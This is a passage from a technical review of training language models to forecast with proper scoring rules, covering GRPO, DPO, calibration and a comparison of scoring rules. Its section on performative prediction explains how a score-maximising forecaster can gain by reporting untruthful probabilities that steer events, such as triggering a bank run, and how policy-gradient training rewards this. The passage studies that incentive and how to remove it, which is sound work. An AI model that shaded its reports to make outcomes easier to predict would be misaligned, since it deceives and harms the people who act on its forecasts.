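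To find out why, they replaced the model's reasoning on a question with reasoning from another question that had led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. So the final token mostly repeats the answer already reached in the reasoning, and its probability reflects how clearly the reasoning points to that answer, not how likely the answer is to be right. On the tariff question, a model's reasoning might end by calling an announcement somewhat more likely than not, and the model might then give the token "yes" a probability of 0.99.

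Yaldiz and colleagues tested only answer labels, but a "70" that follows "I put this at about 70%" is presumably also copied from the reasoning. If so, ConfTuner's exact sum provides little gradient after long reasoning. When one number has nearly all the weight, the other numbers' derivatives are close to zero because their weights are, and the favoured number's derivative is close to zero because its reward is almost equal to the average.

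Supervised training on the answer token alone, without reasoning, lowered the smallest model's ECE on the common-sense questions from 0.299 to 0.074 but raised accuracy only from 67.5% to 68.6%. GRPO with reasoning and a right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy to 73.7% but left ECE at 0.244.

Their remedy keeps GRPO for the reasoning and gives the answer token a separate loss. After a right answer, this loss pulls the token's probability towards 1, and after a wrong one it pulls all options towards equal probability. Accuracy stayed at 73.7% and ECE fell to 0.160. However, a model that fits this loss perfectly is still overconfident. Suppose there are two options and the model's answer is right 70% of the time. The average target for the answer token is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. A target of 0 after a wrong answer would bring the average to 0.7, but Yaldiz and colleagues decided against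 this because the model might then write an answer that contradicts its own reasoning.

### Imitating forecasts that turned out well

Supervised learning can also train the reasoning, given good examples of it. Halawi and colleagues had GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 write 16 forecasts with reasoning for each training question, and kept those with a better Brier score than the aggregate forecast of a human crowd. They then fine-tuned GPT-4 to reproduce the kept texts. Since the texts are fixed and the loss is the usual next-token prediction loss, backpropagation can compute its gradient directly.

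Keeping only the reports that beat the crowd biases the training data. Suppose the crowd's forecast of 0.7 is correct and the models write 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 equally often. If the event happens, only 0.8 beats the crowd, and if it doesn't, only 0.6 does. The correct report of 0.7 ties with the crowd, so it never enters the training data. Over many such questions, 70% of the kept reports are 0.8 and 30% are 0.6. A model that imitates them perfectly writes 0.8 most of the time and averages 0.74.

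Halawi and colleagues took two precautions against the overconfidence that their selection could cause. They discarded every forecast more than 0.15 away from the crowd's, and they averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's before training on it. As a result, no training target can differ from the crowd's forecast by more than 0.075. In the example, the reports become 0.75 and 0.65, with an average of 0.72. The precautions work by tying the model to human forecasts, so the method needs a good crowd forecast for every training question.

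Of 73,632 generated texts, 13,253 passed the selection, and the budget allowed training on the 6,000 most recent. The full system, which combines three forecasts from the original GPT-4 with three from the fine-tuned one, had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.186 for the original model alone and 0.149 for the crowd. The system showed no sign of the overconfidence that the selection might have caused, and most of its calibration error on the validation questions came from forecasts that were too cautious. Combining six forecasts may have contributed to that caution, so this result isn't clear evidence about the fine-tuned model itself.

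### Ranking pairs by closeness to the outcome

In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) taught a model to forecast without using crowd forecasts. They had the model write two forecasts with reasoning for each question, and labelled the one closer to the outcome as better. If an event didn't happen, for instance, a forecast of 4% was better than one of 8%. They then trained the model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method for training on pairs of texts in which one is preferred to the other.

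DPO compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy from before training, the reference model π_ref. For a preferred text a and a rejected text b, it maximises

log σ( β [ log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − log(π(b)/π_ref(b)) ] ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β is a setting that controls how far the model may move from the reference. Backpropagation can differentiate all of this, since both texts are fixed.

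However, the ranking discards the size of the differences between scores, which is needed to make a scoring rule proper. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. When it happens, the higher of any two forecasts is closer to the outcome, so 0.9 beats 0.7 in 70% of comparisons, and 0.99 beats 0.9 equally often. Training on rankings alone therefore rewards raising any forecast, including the correct one.

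The Brier score prevents this because it depends on the size of each win and loss. In the earlier ReMax example, 0.9 beats 0.7 more often than not, but its losses are four times as large as its gains. RLOO with two rollouts per question makes the same comparison as the ranked pairs but weights it by these margins, so its average update points back to 0.7. Squaring the error makes no difference to the training used by Turtel and colleagues, because squared and absolute distance rank forecasts in the same order. Their remark that the Brier score's squared error naturally curbs overconfidence therefore holds only for their evaluation.

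How far DPO would push the reports can be calculated. Its loss is a log score for predicting which of the two texts wins, so at the optimum the σ term equals the true winning rate, 0.7. The objective is faithful, but to the ranking instead of the event. If the reference model writes 0.7 and 0.9 equally often, the trained model's odds of writing 0.9 instead of 0.7 become

(0.7/0.3)^(1/β).

Turtel and colleagues set β to 0.1, which gives odds of about 4,800 to 1 in favour of the higher report at a target of 0.7. With a β of 1, the odds would be only 2.3 to 1. Even for an event with a probability of 0.55, a β of 0.1 gives odds of about 7 to 1. The reference model can therefore hold the reports back, but with a β of 0.1 it hardly does so once training is complete.

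In practice training stops much earlier, when the model has moved only part of the way to the optimum. The data contained 9,427 pairs, the trainer adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and accuracy levelled off after four or five passes. However, neither early stopping nor the reference model specifically moves the forecast towards q. The reference model keeps the trained model close to what the untrained model tended to write, and the best stopping point depends on how cautious the untrained model was.

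The results fit this analysis. Turtel and colleagues tested two 14-billion-parameter models on 2,300 later questions from Polymarket. As a control, they trained the same models on randomly ordered pairs. A Brier score below 0.05 means the forecast was within about 0.22 of the outcome, and a score above 0.5 means it missed by more than 0.7.

| Model | Training | Mean Brier score | Below 0.05 | Above 0.5 |
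|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | None | 0.221 | 21.0% | 7.3% |
| Phi-4 | Random order | 0.214 | 20.4% | 6.4% |
| Phi-4 | Ranked by outcome | 0.200 | 35.7% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | None | 0.212 | 23.2% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | Random order | 0.212 | 23.1% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | Ranked by outcome | 0.197 | 32.8% | 8.5% |

The control shows that the models learned from the outcomes and not just from seeing more news. Both models matched the much larger GPT-4o, at 0.196. But very good and very bad forecasts both became more common, as expected if training pushed the reported probabilities towards 0 and 1.

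Pushing forecasts toward 0 or 1 can improve the average score of a model that starts out too cautious. It also does little harm on questions that are nearly settled. Reporting 1 adds only 0.0025 to the expected Brier loss if the target is 0.95, but 0.09 if it is 0.7. The news in this experiment dated from two weeks before each question resolved, when many answers were probably fairly clear. The Brier scores alone don't show how much of the improvement came from better judgement and how much from more extreme forecasts.

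### Scoring the forecast of a reader

In the methods so far, the model itself reports a number or an option. Band and colleagues instead score the forecast a reader makes after reading the model's text. For example, a doctor who reads "I estimate a 60% chance of condition A, though B is possible" can put a probability on each diagnosis. The approach covers phrases like "I am fairly sure" as well as numbers, and one text can support forecasts on several questions.

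Asking people to read every training text would be too slow, so Band and colleagues trained two language models to replace the human reader. One lists the possible answers in the text, and the other assigns a probability to each. The second model scores each answer separately, so the probabilities needn't add up to 1, and the log score alone would favour text that makes every answer look certain. Band and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty, λ times the distance between the total and 1, and prove that the reward is strictly proper again if λ is greater than 1. For example, if the probabilities add up to 1, raising each by 10% adds log 1.1 ≈ 0.095 to the log score but adds 0.1λ to the penalty.

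The substitute reader is a neural network, so its forecast is differentiable with respect to its own parameters. But the text it reads is sampled, so Band and colleagues need reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the text. They use PPO with a penalty for diverging from the starting model.

The starting model comes from supervised training alone. Another language model merges many sampled paragraphs on a topic into one, expressing frequencies as confidence. If 90% of the samples name the same band as the answer to a music question, the merged paragraph states that answer with 90% confidence. Fine-tuning on such paragraphs teaches the model to state how consistent its answers are. This may not match how often they are right, because this step doesn't use the true answers. The reinforcement learning that followed does use them, and it improved both calibration and accuracy. The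 final model was also much better calibrated than one trained with reinforcement learning only to state correct facts, at similar or better accuracy. This held when human readers replaced the substitute reader.

### Scoring rules for ordinary text

Shao and colleagues also train language models with the Brier score, but they apply it to the prediction of the next token. If the model gives token j the probability pⱼ and the training text continues with token x, the score is

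2pₓ − Σ pⱼ²,

summed over every position in the text. Applied to whole texts, the Brier score would require a sum over all possible texts, but at each position the sum runs only over the vocabulary. Models trained from scratch this way did worse than with the usual log score. Switching to the Brier score for fine-tuning helped, and raised LLaMA-7B's translation quality by more than three points on the standard BLEU scale.

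The rule is strictly proper, but it scores the model's distribution over texts, so the optimum is to continue each text as the training corpus would. If commentators in the corpus wrote "a 90% chance" about events that happened 60% of the time, the best-scoring model writes 90% too, because the loss doesn't include the outcomes of those events. The score also doesn't reflect how close two numbers are. If the corpus says "70", probability that the model placed on "69" counts against it as much as probability placed on "12". ConfTuner's loss, by contrast, depends on the distance between each number and the outcome.

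The two goals can conflict even when the outcomes are part of the text. Suppose a trainer appends "100" to every question that resolved yes and "0" to every question that resolved no, then fine-tunes the model on the result. For questions with a target of 0.7, the best next-token prediction gives "100" a probability of 0.7 and "0" a probability of 0.3. These token probabilities are a perfect forecast, but a reader who sees only what the model writes always gets a forecast of complete certainty. That forecast is wrong 42% of the time, because the model writes "100" when the answer is no in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of cases and "0" when the answer is yes in another 21%.

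## Does the highest expected score belong to the true probability?

The true probability has the highest expected score if five conditions hold. The scoring rule must be strictly proper. The forecast must not influence the outcome. The evidence and the model's memory must not contain information about the outcome that was unavailable to forecasters at the cutoff. The model must be able to give the right probability for every question. The expected score must be an average over all questions of the kind the model will face, because on a fixed set of resolved questions, a model that has memorised the answers and reports 0 or 1 scores best.

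If all five conditions hold, any policy that maximises the average score reports the target probability q. Real systems violate some of these conditions, and the effect on the best-scoring report depends on which one fails.

### Reports that vary between samples

The proof of strict properness in the first section compared fixed reports. A language model samples its report, so from the same prompt it may write 0.6 on one run and 0.8 on the next. Let m be the mean of its reports on a question and v their variance. A report of p has an expected Brier loss of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², and averaging this over the reports gives

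expected loss = (m − q)² + v + q(1 − q).

The last term is the unavoidable loss from the first section. The other two are zero only if the model writes q every time.

A correct average forecast is therefore not enough to minimize expected loss. Suppose q is 0.7 and a model writes 0.4 half the time and 1.0 the other half. Its mean is right, but its variance is 0.09, so its expected loss is 0.30. A model that always writes 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21, which is unavoidable. The model at the end of the previous section, which writes only "100" or "0", also has the right mean, but its variance is 0.21, so its expected loss is 0.42, twice the unavoidable amount.

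Other strictly proper rules have different formulas but the same optimum. Under each of them, any report other than q has a lower expected score than q, so a mixture that includes such reports does too. The reasoning may differ between rollouts, but at the optimum every rollout with the same evidence ends with the same reported probability.

Many users, however, ask the model several times and average the answers. Averaging k independent samples shrinks the variance term to v/k, while training on single samples penalises the full v. Always writing q minimises both the single-sample loss and the loss of the average, but the two losses can rank imperfect models differently. If q is 0.7, a model that always writes 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25 however many answers the user averages. A model that writes 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability has an expected loss of 0.30 on a single sample, but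 only 0.21 + 0.09/5 = 0.228 on the average of five. Training on single samples therefore favours the first model, although the second is better for a user who averages five answers.

Turtel and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from a statistical model that divides differences in Brier score into bias, information and noise, where noise is variation in the forecasts unrelated to the outcome. They suggest that a forecaster with little bias but more noise may be attractive if users can average repeated forecasts, while a less noisy one may be better if users act on each forecast directly. They also propose combining models trained with different rewards, because the models' errors may complement each other, but leave testing this to future work.

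An evaluator can measure how much averaging would help without knowing q. For any set of reports on one question, and whatever the outcome,

average loss of the reports = loss of their mean + variance of the reports.

If an event happens, reports of 0.4 and 1.0 have Brier losses of 0.36 and 0, which average 0.18. The mean report of 0.7 has a loss of 0.09, and the difference is the variance of the reports. This matters when comparing published results, because scoring each sample separately, as Turtel and colleagues do in their main evaluation, gives a worse Brier score than averaging the same samples first.

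All of this assumes that the samples share the same evidence. If each rollout does its own search, some of the spread between reports reflects differences in what the rollouts found, and averaging honest reports can give a forecast that is too cautious. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 0.5, and two rollouts each find a different source. The sources are independent, each is right 80% of the time, and both point to yes. Each rollout should report 0.8, which is what single-sample training teaches it to do. The average is then also 0.8, but someone who had read both sources would report 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94. Reaching 0.94 requires a separate rule for combining reports, which a trainer could also fit with a proper score.

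### Numbers the model cannot write

The target probability q can be any number between 0 and 1, but a model usually writes one or two decimal places. As with ConfTuner, the best report under the Brier score is the number closest to q that the model can write. If q is 0.73 and the model writes only tenths, always writing 0.7 adds 0.0009 to the expected loss. Writing 0.7 with probability 0.7 and 0.8 with probability 0.3 gives a mean of exactly 0.73, but the variance adds 0.0021 to the expected loss. Random reports do better only if a user averages three or more samples.

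Under the Brier score, rounding lowers the expected score by at most the square of half a step, which is 0.0025 for tenths and 0.000025 for whole percentages. Whole percentages are therefore precise enough for almost any purpose. Under the log score, the nearest step can be the wrong report when q is close to 0 or 1. If q is 0.004 and the model reports whole percentages, the nearest is 0, but a report of 0 receives an infinite penalty if the event happens. The best report is 0.01, even though it is further from q.

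### Missing evidence and poor use of evidence

A forecasting agent that does its own research can miss an important article, or find it but derive a poor probability from it. The main theorem in *AlphaBet* shows that a strictly proper score penalises both errors, and that the two penalties add together.

The theorem distinguishes three probabilities for a question on a given date:

- q is the probability of the event given everything in the news archive up to that date.
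- h is the probability given only the articles the agent has found, together with any notes it kept from earlier dates.
- p is the agent's report.

Let D(a, b) be the expected reward a forecaster loses by reporting b when the right answer is a. For a yes-or-no question and the Brier score, this is (a − b)². The agent's regret is the difference between its expected score and that of an ideal forecaster who reports q on every date. The theorem states that

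regret = average of [D(q, h) + D(h, p)], summed over the dates.

The first term is the information gap and the second is the reporting gap. The ideal forecaster's score doesn't depend on how the agent behaves, so maximising the expected score is the same as minimising the sum of the gaps. The sum is zero only if the agent finds everything that matters and reports it correctly, so that p = h = q on every date.

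For example, the archive supports a probability of 0.1 on 60 of the 100 questions from the first section and 0.6 on the other 40. An agent that finds nothing can't tell the two groups apart, so h is the base rate of 0.3 on every question, and the information gap is 0.06, as calculated in that section. If the agent then reports 0.4 throughout, the reporting gap is (0.3 − 0.4)² = 0.01, for a total of 0.07. The mean squared difference between 0.4 and the targets is also 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.07.

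The gaps add up only on average. The mistaken report of 0.4 is closer to the target than 0.3 is on each of the 40 questions with a target of 0.6, and further away on the other 60. These effects cancel because h is the average of q over all the questions that look the same to the agent.

The proof follows the same idea. Write S(p) for the score that a report of p receives once the outcome is known. The regret on one date is the expected value of S(q) − S(p), which we can split by inserting the score of h:

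S(q) − S(p) = [S(q) − S(h)] + [S(h) − S(p)].

Given the whole archive and what the agent found, the event has probability q, so the expected value of the first bracket is D(q, h) by definition. Given only what the agent found and what it reported, the event has probability h, so the expected value of the second bracket is D(h, p). Summing these values over the dates and averaging over questions gives the theorem.

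Each step rules out one of the two kinds of leak from the first section. The first step requires that the agent's findings and notes contain no information about the outcome beyond what is in the archive up to that date. An article published later would violate this. The second step requires that the report contain no information about the outcome beyond what is in the findings and notes. The report would violate this if the model remembered the outcome.

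The choice of forecast dates can also give away information about the outcome. Suppose a trainer sets each date two weeks before the question resolves. If the tariff announcement comes on 10 February, the forecast date is 27 January. If no announcement comes by the deadline of 1 March, the date is 15 February. A model could learn that a date close to the deadline means no. The score would still be proper, but the model would learn a q that doesn't exist in live forecasting, where nobody knows when the question will resolve.

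### One outcome, several dates

*AlphaBet* has the agent forecast the same event on several dates and scores each forecast against the eventual outcome. Its training set contains 1,028 events and 3,965 combinations of event and date. The right probability changes as news comes in, so scoring every forecast of an event against the same outcome may seem wrong.

The theorem covers this case because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even if the terms depend on each other. Suppose that on 15 January the evidence supports a probability of 0.4 for the tariff announcement, that a month later it supports 0.8, and that the tariff is then announced. Both forecasts are scored against a yes, which pushes the January forecast up. But among all the questions where the evidence supports 0.4 on the forecast date, 60% resolve no and push the forecast down. The best report for January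 is therefore still 0.4, whatever the best report for February is.

Forecasts on the same event depend on the same outcome, though. If an unlikely event happens, it pushes the reports for all of its dates upwards. So 3,965 forecasts on 1,028 events provide less independent evidence than forecasts on 3,965 separate events would.

In one version of *AlphaBet*, the agent also keeps a notebook of evidence and open questions for the next date. Good notes in January can reduce the information gap in February, and the theorem's total includes this benefit. But training rewards each date's rollout only for that date's forecast, so the notes get no credit for improving later forecasts. The training updates therefore follow an approximation to the theorem's objective.

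### What the decomposition leaves open

The total score can improve while one of the gaps widens. Suppose an agent reads everything relevant to the 100 questions but always reports 0.3 too high, so it writes 0.4 and 0.9 instead of 0.1 and 0.6. It has no information gap and a reporting gap of 0.09. If training taught it to stop searching and always write the base rate, its score would improve, because it would have an information gap of 0.06 and no reporting gap. The optimum requires good research, but when a learning algorithm improves the policy in small steps, adjusting the number may be easier than improving the research.

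Training can reduce how much a model searches. *AlphaBet* compares its agent with OpenForecaster, which trains the same base model on articles retrieved in advance. When the trained OpenForecaster model had to do its own research, it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. Both gaps narrowed in *AlphaBet*'s own agent, which searches during training.

The theorem also describes an ideal that a real model may only be able to approach. Suppose a model can recognise the 40 stronger cases among the 100 questions, but always reports 0.2 more for them than for the rest, when the real difference is 0.5. It then gets its best Brier score by reporting 0.22 on the weaker cases and 0.42 on the stronger ones. The average report equals the base rate of 0.3, but every individual report is wrong, and more training under the same limitation wouldn't help. The best reports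 may be different under other strictly proper rules, because those rules weight errors differently across the probability scale.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

A forecast can change the probability of the event it predicts. For example, a widely read forecast that a bank will fail may lead customers to withdraw their money, making failure more likely. Let f(p) be the probability of the event after the forecaster has reported p. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a report p a fixed point if f(p) = p, which means that it is still accurate after people have reacted to it. They treat fixed points as the honest reports and ask whether these get the best expected score.

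In general they don't. Suppose f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The only fixed point is 0.6, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, and its expected Brier loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the forecaster reports 1.0 instead, the probability of the event rises to 0.8. The report is now wrong by 0.2, but the expected loss is only 0.20, because an event with a probability of 0.8 is easier to predict than one with a probability of 0.6. In fact, the expected loss for any report is

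f(p) − 2p · f(p) + p² = 0.3 − 0.1p,

so a higher report always scores better.

The derivative of the expected reward shows the two incentives at work. For the Brier score it is

2(f(p) − p) + f′(p)(2p − 1),

where f′(p), the slope of f, measures how strongly the report influences the event. The first part pulls the report towards the actual probability. The second is the reward for influence, and it favours whatever makes the outcome more predictable. At a fixed point the first part is zero, so the fixed point can be optimal only if the second part is zero too. This requires either no influence at that point or a probability of exactly 0.5.

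The next table keeps the fixed point at 0.6, where the expected loss is always 0.24, and varies the slope of a straight-line f.

| Slope of f | Best-scoring report | Probability after the report | Error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 0.2 | 0.633 | 0.607 | 0.027 | 0.239 |
| 0.4 | 0.800 | 0.680 | 0.120 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.8 | 1.000 | 0.920 | 0.080 | 0.080 |

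Weak influence causes only a small error. The error is largest when influence is moderate. When influence is very strong, the forecaster can report 1.0 and make it nearly true, so the report is fairly accurate, but the forecaster has largely caused the event.

Oesterheld and colleagues give a bank run as an example, with

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

This function has three fixed points: 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A report of 0.1 is honest and leaves the bank fairly safe, with an expected Brier loss of 0.09. But the best-scoring report is 1.0, which raises the probability of a run to 0.946 and has an expected loss of 0.054. A forecaster that optimized only its score would therefore report 1.0 and very likely cause a run.

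Forecasts can also reduce the chance of the event, as a flood warning does if people reinforce the dykes. With f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, the fixed point is again 0.6, but the report with the best expected score is 0.575, which makes the event's probability 0.6125. The forecaster slightly understates the danger because a weaker warning makes the flood more likely and therefore easier to predict.

### How large the error can get

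Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such examples exist for every strictly proper rule. For any report other than complete certainty, there is some f that makes it the only fixed point even though another report scores higher. Their construction starts from f(p) = p, where every report comes true. Every report is then honest, so the forecaster picks the one with the highest expected score, which for the Brier rule is 0 or 1. If f is changed very slightly so that only one fixed point remains, the scores also change only slightly, and some other report still scores higher than the fixed point.

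They also consider functions f drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions. With probability 1, none of the best-scoring reports strictly between 0 and 1 is a fixed point, because the reward for influence in the derivative above would have to be exactly zero at that point.

The size of the error has a limit, however. For a yes-or-no question and the Brier score, if the slope of f is never steeper than L in either direction, the best-scoring report satisfies

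|p − f(p)| ≤ L · |p − 0.5| ≤ L/2.

If raising the report by ten percentage points moves the event's probability by at most one point, L is 0.1 and the error is at most five percentage points. When L is below 1, there is only one fixed point p*, and the distance |p − p*| is at most L/(1 − L) times |p − 0.5|. In the example with a slope of 0.5, this bound is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4.

For yes-or-no questions, a better scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, but the penalty for a small misreport then varies enormously with the true probability. Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules in which the honest forecaster's expected reward grows exponentially with the reported probability, roughly as e^(Kp), and the error is at most L/K. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 when L is 0.5 requires K = 50. A small misreport then loses about 4,000 times as much expected reward when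 the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2, so a model trained with this reward would learn almost nothing about probabilities near 1/2. The paper proves that the penalty varies in this extreme way under every rule with a comparably tight bound. For questions with three or more possible answers, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and the smallest bound that any rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to L when L is small.

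When there are several fixed points, as in the bank example, the forecaster has an incentive to choose the one with the best score, even under a rule that keeps reports close to fixed points.

In simulations with five possible outcomes and random linear functions f, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring report and the actual probabilities was 0.100. In a quarter of the 948 completed runs, the distance was at least 0.138. These are toy models, and nobody knows how strongly a real forecast affects the event it predicts. For a forecast by one obscure system among many, the slope of f is probably close to zero.

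### Resolved questions and live questions

Training on resolved questions doesn't reward influence. If the model in Turtel and colleagues' setup reports 1.0 instead of 0.6 on the Indian tariffs, the Trump administration's decision, which is already known, stays the same. The slope of f is therefore zero, and the highest expected score again comes from reporting q.

The published forecasts of such a model can still be wrong, because it learned from events that its forecasts didn't affect. Suppose it starts by reporting 0.3 in the world where f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The event then happens 45% of the time. If the model is retrained on these outcomes, it reports 0.45, which raises the frequency to 52.5%. Further rounds move its report to 0.525, 0.5625, 0.581 and eventually 0.6. Each round treats the recorded outcomes as fixed, so the model reaches the honest report without any incentive to change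 the world.

*Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson) analyses this kind of training, and the 2023 paper includes its results. A stop-gradient makes the software treat a quantity, here f(p), as a constant when it computes derivatives. The trainer adjusts the report to fit the current probability of the event but ignores the report's effect on that probability. The stop-gradient removes the second part of the derivative above and leaves 2(f(p) − p), which is zero only at a fixed point.

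If there are several fixed points, the starting report determines which one retraining reaches. In the bank example, repeated retraining leads from a report of 0.5 to 0.1, and from 0.7 to 0.9. People would not always choose the outcome reached this way, but at least the forecaster isn't choosing it to raise its score.

Live training, in which the model publishes its forecast, waits for the outcome and then learns from the reward, can work differently. If the trainer can differentiate the score with respect to the report, the update treats the observed outcome as given, which amounts to a stop-gradient. A policy gradient instead makes a report more likely if good rewards tend to follow it, for whatever reason. If a report of 1.0 is followed by an average loss of 0.20 and a report of 0.6 by 0.24, the policy moves towards 1.0. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore warn that policy gradients, the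 usual method for language-model forecasters, would lead to the best-scoring report instead of the fixed point.

The choice of baseline affects how much training rewards a forecast for influencing the outcome. GRPO and RLOO compare several rollouts on the same question. Suppose two rollouts report 0.6 and 1.0, the system publishes one of them at random, and the trainer scores both against the single outcome that follows. If the system publishes 0.6, the event has a probability of 0.6, and the expected losses are 0.24 for the report of 0.6 and 0.40 for the report of 1.0. If it publishes 1.0, the probability is 0.8 and both reports have an expected loss of 0.20. On average, the report of 0.6 loses 0.22 and the report of 1.0 loses 0.30. Publishing 1.0 makes the event easier to predict, but this lowers the other rollout's expected loss too. When the reports in a group are close together, subtracting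 the group's mean removes nearly all of the reward for influencing the outcome. Subtracting a running average of past rewards doesn't remove it, because that baseline is the same whichever forecast the system publishes.

The advantages in such a group add up to zero, so the rollouts effectively compete with each other. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition as a general way to avoid the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues mention another method, from research on training agents with human approval, which samples the action that affects the world separately from the action that receives the score. A forecasting system could publish one rollout and train only on others. The scored reports would then not influence the outcome, so the policy gradient would act as if it contained a stop-gradient.

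FutureWorld, the environment with daily questions described earlier, trains on open questions, but its forecasts can stay private until the outcomes are known. If they do, f has a slope of zero there too. This would change if the forecasts moved a market price, or if the agent could post messages or place trades during a rollout, because a policy gradient also reinforces actions that make an event easier to predict.

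Selection outside the training loop can also reward forecasters for influencing events. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that if developers search over training settings and keep the version that scores best on live questions, they favour versions whose forecasts make events more predictable, even if every update contains a stop-gradient. The same applies to a company that runs several published forecasters and keeps the one with the best Brier score.

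## Does it matter which scoring rule is used and how invalid answers are punished?

All strictly proper rules have the same optimum, but training usually stops short of it, and the rules differ in which errors they correct most strongly. Suppose an event has a target probability of 0.001 and a model reports 0.01, which is ten times too high. Compared with an honest report, this adds 0.009² = 0.000081 to the expected Brier loss. It adds

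0.001 · log(0.001/0.01) + 0.999 · log(0.999/0.99) ≈ 0.0067

to the expected log loss, measured in nats, the unit of the log score with natural logarithms.

The two scores use different scales, so these numbers mean little until we compare them with the losses from an error of the same size elsewhere. If the target is 0.5 and the model reports 0.509, the excess Brier loss is again 0.000081, but the excess log loss is only 0.00016. The log score therefore penalizes reporting 0.01 instead of 0.001 about 40 times as much as this error, while the Brier score penalizes both equally. The log score's weighting suits an insurer who sets a premium from the forecast, because a forecast of 0.01 instead of 0.001 makes the premium ten times too high, but neither error matters to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

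### How strongly each rule corrects an error

For a yes-or-no question and a smooth proper rule, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to the report p is

w(p) · (q − p),

where w(p) is a weight that is never negative. The difference q − p gives the direction of the correction, and the weight gives its strength. The Brier reward has a constant weight of 2. The log score has a weight of 1/(p(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1.

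A designer can also choose the weight first and derive the rule from it. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel and colleagues test two such rules, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8), from a family whose weights are proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1). Beta(2,8) puts the most weight at 0.125, and Beta(8,8) concentrates its weight around 0.5. Beta(1,1) is the Brier score up to a constant factor. They also test the spherical score, which is the probability given to the actual outcome divided by √(p² + (1 − p)²). Without the division, it would be the linear reward from the first section, which encourages exaggeration.

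The table gives the weight of each rule at four reports, relative to its weight at 0.5.

| Rule | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log | 25 | 2.8 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Spherical | 0.36 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Beta(2,8) | 2.4 | 12 | 1 | 0.00002 |
| Beta(8,8) | almost 0 | 0.0008 | 1 | 0.0008 |

Policy gradient training relies on differences in reward between rollouts, and these differences get smaller as the scoring rule's weight does. Under Beta(8,8), reports of 0.05 and 0.1 receive almost the same reward whatever the outcome, so the model learns almost nothing about which is better.

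### Rare events and unbounded rewards

The log score has no lower limit, so a single unlikely event can produce a very large penalty. If two rollouts report 0.01 and 0.001 for an event with a target probability of 0.01, and the event happens, their log rewards are −4.6 and −6.9, a difference of 2.3. Their Brier rewards are −0.980 and −0.998, a difference of 0.018. Reports of 0.5 and 0.6 on an even question differ by about 0.2 under the log score and 0.1 under the Brier score, whichever way the question resolves. The difference on the unlikely event is therefore about ten times the difference on the even question under the log score, but only about a fifth of it under the Brier score.

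Under the log score, an outcome that the model considered very unlikely can dominate a batch's update. Most batches contain no such outcome, so the gradient estimates can vary a great deal from one batch to the next. The Brier score avoids this problem, but the model learns very little from it about the difference between probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001.

Mantic reports in its guest post for Thinking Machines that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score. It suggests that the Brier score's limited range may reduce the variance of the gradient estimates. The post gives no figures for this comparison, so we don't know how large the difference was or whether a lower learning rate would have removed it. Mantic trained with the Brier score even though it evaluates its model with a log score. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues write in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning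 to Predict the Future* that a trainer can more safely leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation because the Brier score is bounded.

### Five rules on the same questions

The most direct evidence on the choice of rule comes from Turtel and colleagues, who trained GPT-OSS-120B once with each of the five rules and kept everything else the same in a study published in August 2026. The questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026 and resolved 7 to 90 days after the forecast. Training ran for 200 steps with a batch size of 32 and eight rollouts per question. If the batch size counts questions, the model saw 6,400 of the 7,076 training questions. Each update subtracted the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

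They then sampled five forecasts for each of 965 held-out questions. AUC-ROC (also called AUROC) measures how well the forecasts rank questions whose answer is yes above those whose answer is no.

| Training reward | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | ECE (lower is better) | AUC-ROC (higher is better) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
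| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

Training with every rule improved the Brier score over the untrained model. The improvement was statistically significant at the 1% level for four rules and at the 5% level for Beta(8,8).

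The order of the best four is much less certain. When Turtel and colleagues scored only one forecast per question, Beta(2,8) came first with a Brier score of 0.1653 and the log reward came fourth with 0.1665. When they took the median of five forecasts, the Brier reward came first with 0.1610.

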